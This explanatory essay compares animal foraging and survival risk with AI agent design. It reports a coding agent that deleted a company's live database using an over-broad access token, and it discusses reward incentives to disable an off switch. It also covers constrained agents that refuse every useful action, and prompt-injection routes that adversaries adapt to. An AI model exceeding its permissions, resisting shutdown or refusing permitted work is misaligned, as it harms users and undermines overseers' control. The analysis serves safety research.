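Trained agents explored a new landscape in widening loops and then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred food patches where they had seen more cows and avoided those where they had met more predators. They typically slept in corners, where predators reached them less often. Agents need memory to return to food and choose between patches, since most patches are out of sight, and agents whose networks had no memory performed much worse.

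Agents developed this caution slowly. Early in training, they stayed near their starting point for long periods. They then began to travel farther, and their defence against predators improved gradually after that.

The formula is also more lenient than Simmons-Edler and colleagues' description of it. They write that the agent earns a positive reward only when all four reserves are above the threshold, but an agent with two low reserves still receives 0.1 per step. The reward turns negative only when at least three are low. While it is negative, each further step lowers the agent's total, and the formula contains no penalty for death. An agent with no prospect of recovering would therefore score higher by letting a predator catch it.

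## What stands for death, hunger and predators in a machine

For an animal, death always means no more offspring. The designer of a learning agent has to choose what value to assign to death, and a bad choice can give the agent a reason to seek death, as ForageWorld's reward formula does. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes another such agent, from a 2016 model, that heads straight for a "death" state it can never leave.

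### Whose loss counts

A vole foraging at dusk risks only its own life for food, but when a machine makes a mistake, other people usually bear the loss.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, used for testing. It reportedly used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The backups were on the same volume. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a single request deleted everything, and that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, halting some clients' business.

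Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but it later did. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* mentions the "disaster backups" that Railway keeps in case its own equipment fails. The agent and PocketOS could not undo the deletion, but Railway, as the host, could. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends on what other people can repair, which the agent may not know.

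The deletion did not destroy the agent or use up its reserves, so it would cause no harm in a model where only the agent's own destruction counts as death. The designer has to define harm by the state of the world, for example whether the database still exists, whether anyone can restore it and how many people depend on it. If H is the harm to everyone affected and z is its probability, an agent should take a shortcut only if it gains more than zH.

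Under the asset-protection principle, an animal with little left to lose should accept more danger, but an agent nearing the end of a task should not do so when others would bear the loss. Suppose an agent has 2 units of reward left to earn, and a shortcut worth 0.5 units has a 1 per cent chance of destroying a database worth 10,000 units to its users. If the agent counts only its own lost reward, it expects to lose 0.02 units and takes the shortcut. If it counts the users' loss, it expects to do 100 units of harm and refuses. The database is worth the same to its users however close the agent is to finishing, so reserves and deadlines should affect only the risks the agent takes with its own resources.

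Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the host, Railway, changed the agent's environment by extending a policy that delays deletions for 48 hours. If someone notices 95 per cent of mistaken deletions in that time, the risk of permanent loss falls by a factor of 20, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. A bird caught by a predator has no similar chance to reverse its decision. The delay works only for actions that a host can hold back, and would not help if an agent published a secret.

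### An agent that never gets hungry

An animal that never leaves its refuge starves, which limits how cautious it can be. A machine that does nothing usually loses only reward, and a safety constraint takes priority over reward. Suppose a designer bars every action whose pessimistic harm estimate is above 0.01, and every useful action available to a new agent has an estimate of at least 0.02. If the designer counts refusal as harmless, the agent must refuse every useful action. Multiplying the reward by ten would not change this, and refusing produces no data that could lower the estimates.

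A Lagrangian agent can get stuck in the same way. If its harm budget is zero, the weight it gives to harm, λ, can rise but never fall, because harm is never negative. If a job earns 1 unit and does 0.02 units of harm on average, the agent refuses it once λ passes 50 and never accepts it again. With a budget above zero, λ falls while the agent refuses, so the agent eventually accepts the job again.

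Discounting is only a weak stand-in for hunger. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that delays a job worth 10 units by one step loses 0.1 units. But if the constraint bars the job, the agent has nothing to gain by hurrying.

A better substitute for hunger is the harm that delay does to the people who are waiting. Suppose an agent could repair a town's water pump. The repair has a pessimistic harm of 0.05, and each hour without water does 0.02 units of harm. A limit of 0.04 on the harm from any action would bar the repair however long the town went without water. If the designer also counts the harm from waiting, the repair is less harmful than any wait longer than 2.5 hours. The agent should then wait for an engineer who can arrive in one hour, but not for one who needs ten.

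Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents a more literal hunger. The agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, so an agent with 20 units that stayed still without food would die after 20 steps. This penalises idleness, but it makes the agent's own survival its reason to act, and would push it to act even when nobody needed anything done.

If a designer sets the penalty for delay too high, the agent will treat every unfinished job as a disaster and, like a starving vole, have reason to take almost any risk. The penalty should therefore match what people lose by waiting, and it should stop once someone else takes over the job.

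### Good years, bad years and identical copies

Animals have hazard priors partly because earlier animals without them died. A lineage can survive many such deaths if they come a few at a time, but may not if they come all at once.

Suppose a lineage doubles in good years and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in bad ones, and the two are equally common. Its average yearly factor is (2 + 0.4)/2, or 1.2. But growth multiplies, so one good year and one bad year leave it at 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, of its original size. Its long-run factor per year is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, so it shrinks over time. A lineage that multiplies by 1.1 every year does better, despite its lower average.

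| Members that gamble each year | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Long-run factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One in six | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.11 |

After ten good years and ten bad ones, 1,000 gamblers have become about 107, while 1,000 steady animals have become about 6,700. The gamblers' expected number is higher, at about 38,000, but most of that comes from a few extremely lucky sequences of years. The gamblers finish ahead only if at least 13 of the 20 years are good, which has a probability of 13 per cent.

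*Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* describes bet-hedging, in which a lineage gives up some average success so that its success varies less between generations. The steady lineage does this by playing safe. A lineage can also spread its members across different strategies so that they don't all fail together. In this example, it does best when about one member in six gambles.

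The result changes if each animal has its own good and bad years. In a large lineage, about half the members multiply by 2 and half by 0.4 every year, so the lineage grows by a factor of 1.2 and overtakes the steady one. In *The origin of risk aversion*, Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) derived a general model in which natural selection favours risk aversion when individuals share the same risk and risk neutrality when their risks are independent.

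The long-run factor isn't enough to judge every case. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* shows that a lineage's chance of survival also depends on how much its growth varies. In the simulations of *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, competition among many types in a finite population favoured risk-taking. The long-run factor also can't rank options that could all end in total loss, because if one possible year would kill every member, the factor is zero however good the other years are.

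Copies of one deployed system share errors, much as some animals share bad years. Suppose 1,000 copies each do a job that has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying a customer's database, and the host can restore only ten databases before the customers suffer lasting damage. On average, the copies destroy one database whether their errors are independent or shared. But the chance of losing more than ten is about 1 in 100 million if the errors are independent, and 1 in 1,000 if one flaw makes every copy fail together.

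Shared risks call for more caution than independent ones when losses multiply or when too many happen at once for people to repair. If each lost database did the same harm regardless of how many others were lost, only the average loss would matter, and the designer could treat shared and independent errors alike.

Identical copies also have an advantage over animals. A developer can correct every copy after one accident, whereas a bird killed by a hawk cannot correct the beliefs of other birds. The developer benefits most if only a few copies take the risk at first. If ten copies try the new job before the rest, a shared flaw destroys ten databases, which the host can restore, and the developer can fix the other 990 copies in time. This works only if the flaw shows up under the trial's conditions, and a thousand copies repeating the same safe test may provide little more evidence than one.

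### Hazards that respond

A cliff is equally dangerous whether or not anyone is careful near it, but a predator adjusts to its prey. In what Brown and colleagues call a game of "stealth and fear", a deer stays somewhat apprehensive even when it has noticed nothing. Let m′ be the rate at which it then expects to encounter a lion, and M the true rate when a lion is present. After a lion has been nearby for time t, the deer's estimate is

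m(t) = m′ + (M − m′)(1 − exp(−at))

where a is how quickly the deer picks up signs of the lion. If m′ is 0.1, M is 1 and a is 0.1 per minute, the estimate reaches 0.67 after ten minutes. The deer becomes harder to catch as its estimate rises. The lion should leave when its chance of a kill per minute has fallen to the average it could achieve by moving on to other deer. The best m′ depends on how long lions stay, and how long they should stay depends on m′, so researchers have to solve for both together.

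Brown and colleagues describe how this could affect an area with about 25 mountain lions and 5,000 mule deer. If five lions died, the deer could become less vigilant within days, making hunting easier for the other 20. If the number of lions rose to about 35, the deer might become so wary that some lions would starve or leave. Predators therefore gain more from hunting when prey relax, whereas a cliff doesn't become more dangerous after a year without accidents.

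People who attack a software agent can also adapt to its behaviour. Suppose an agent reads emails and web pages but has time to check only one of the two for malicious instructions. If 80 per cent of these instructions arrive by email whatever the agent does, it should always check email, and it will miss 20 per cent. But an adversary who learns this rule will use only web pages, and the agent will miss every instruction. If the agent instead picks one at random each time, it will miss half, whichever route the adversary uses.

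How often the agent should check each route depends on the harm an attack by that route could do. If an attack by email does 3 units of harm and one by web page does 1, the agent should check email three quarters of the time and web pages the remaining quarter. Either attack then does 0.75 units of harm on average (3 × 1/4 for email and 1 × 3/4 for web pages), so the adversary gains nothing by switching. Random checks are worse against a hazard that doesn't respond, since an agent that checks each route half the time misses 50 per cent of the instructions, compared with 20 per cent under a fixed rule. The designer therefore needs to know which kind of hazard the agent faces.

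The rule that n harmless tries limit the chance of harm to about 3/n also fails against an adversary, who could keep a website harmless for 3,000 visits and attack on the next.

### Survival and the off switch

A designer who copies the vole faithfully gives the agent a reason to resist its owner. The vole's equation includes the probability of death and what the vole would lose by dying, but not the cause of death, so an agent that uses it would treat being switched off like being killed by a hawk. Suppose an agent expects 20 units of future reward if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the owner will switch it off today, disabling the switch is worth 10 units to the agent.

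An agent can have an incentive to avoid shutdown without being rewarded for survival, because it must keep running to achieve most other goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines this argument and two formal versions of it. In a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, an agent can block a shutdown button, press it or leave it alone. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences and cares only about what follows from tampering with the button. Such an agent will block the button if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and press it if it prefers what it expects after a press.

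The other version, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations that the agent never met in training. Suppose shutting down gives a reward of 1 once, and another state gives 0.05 at every step forever, which is worth 0.5 in total when γ is 0.9. The agent should then shut down. If the two rewards are swapped, continuing to run is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0.05. Both sets of rewards are equally consistent with training, because the agent met neither state. With nine such lasting states, shutting down is best in at most a tenth of the possible arrangements of the rewards.

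Thorstad objects that this version treats every arrangement consistent with training as equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even though it has never encountered one. Training on requests to stop could likewise carry over to new situations. Thorstad also argues that an agent may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that outweigh its interest in continuing.

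A request to stop can also change what the agent believes. Suppose an agent's plan is worth 1 unit if harmless and −10 if harmful. If the agent puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent, the plan is worth 0.45. Suppose people ask the agent to stop in 90 per cent of harmful cases and 5 per cent of harmless ones. After a request, the chance of harm rises to 49 per cent and the plan's value falls to about −4.4, so the agent should stop. The argument fails if the agent thinks people ask just as often when nothing is wrong, or if its reward ignores the harm people are worried about.

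Defining hazards outside the agent also lets a designer penalize some events and not others. For example, the designer can subtract 50 units from a robot's reward for falling off a cliff, to reflect the cost of repair, and nothing for being switched off. The robot then has a reason to avoid the cliff that doesn't apply to the switch. It still loses future reward while it is off, so leaving out the penalty removes only part of its reason to resist being switched off.

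Bounded goals reduce what the agent could gain by running longer. A homeostatic reward like ForageWorld's depends only on keeping reserves above a set level, so an agent gains nothing by hoarding, but it can still earn up to 50 units by running for another 100 steps. If the goal instead has a limited total, such as 10 units for ten finished reports, an agent that is 99 per cent sure it has finished can gain at most 0.1 units from further checks, and a penalty of 0.2 units per step would make it stop.

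The designer could also compensate the agent for the reward it loses when someone switches it off. If the agent expects 10 more units of reward, giving it 9 leaves it a reason to resist shutdown, and giving it 11 creates a reason to seek shutdown. Only 10 units make it indifferent, and the right amount changes as the agent works.

Another proposal is to train agents to be neutral about run length, with no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that such agents perform worse when a longer run would be useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run, while a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. A neutral agent also has no reason to avoid a fall that merely ends its run early, so the designer still has to penalize it for the damage.

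*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) and *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that current models usually stop when told to and seldom break rules to reach a goal.

An agent that stops for anyone who asks is also easy to exploit, because an adversary can hide a request to stop in a file that the agent will read. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave their agents a tool to check whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. With this check, a designer can remove the agent's reasons to resist its operator without letting anyone else switch it off.
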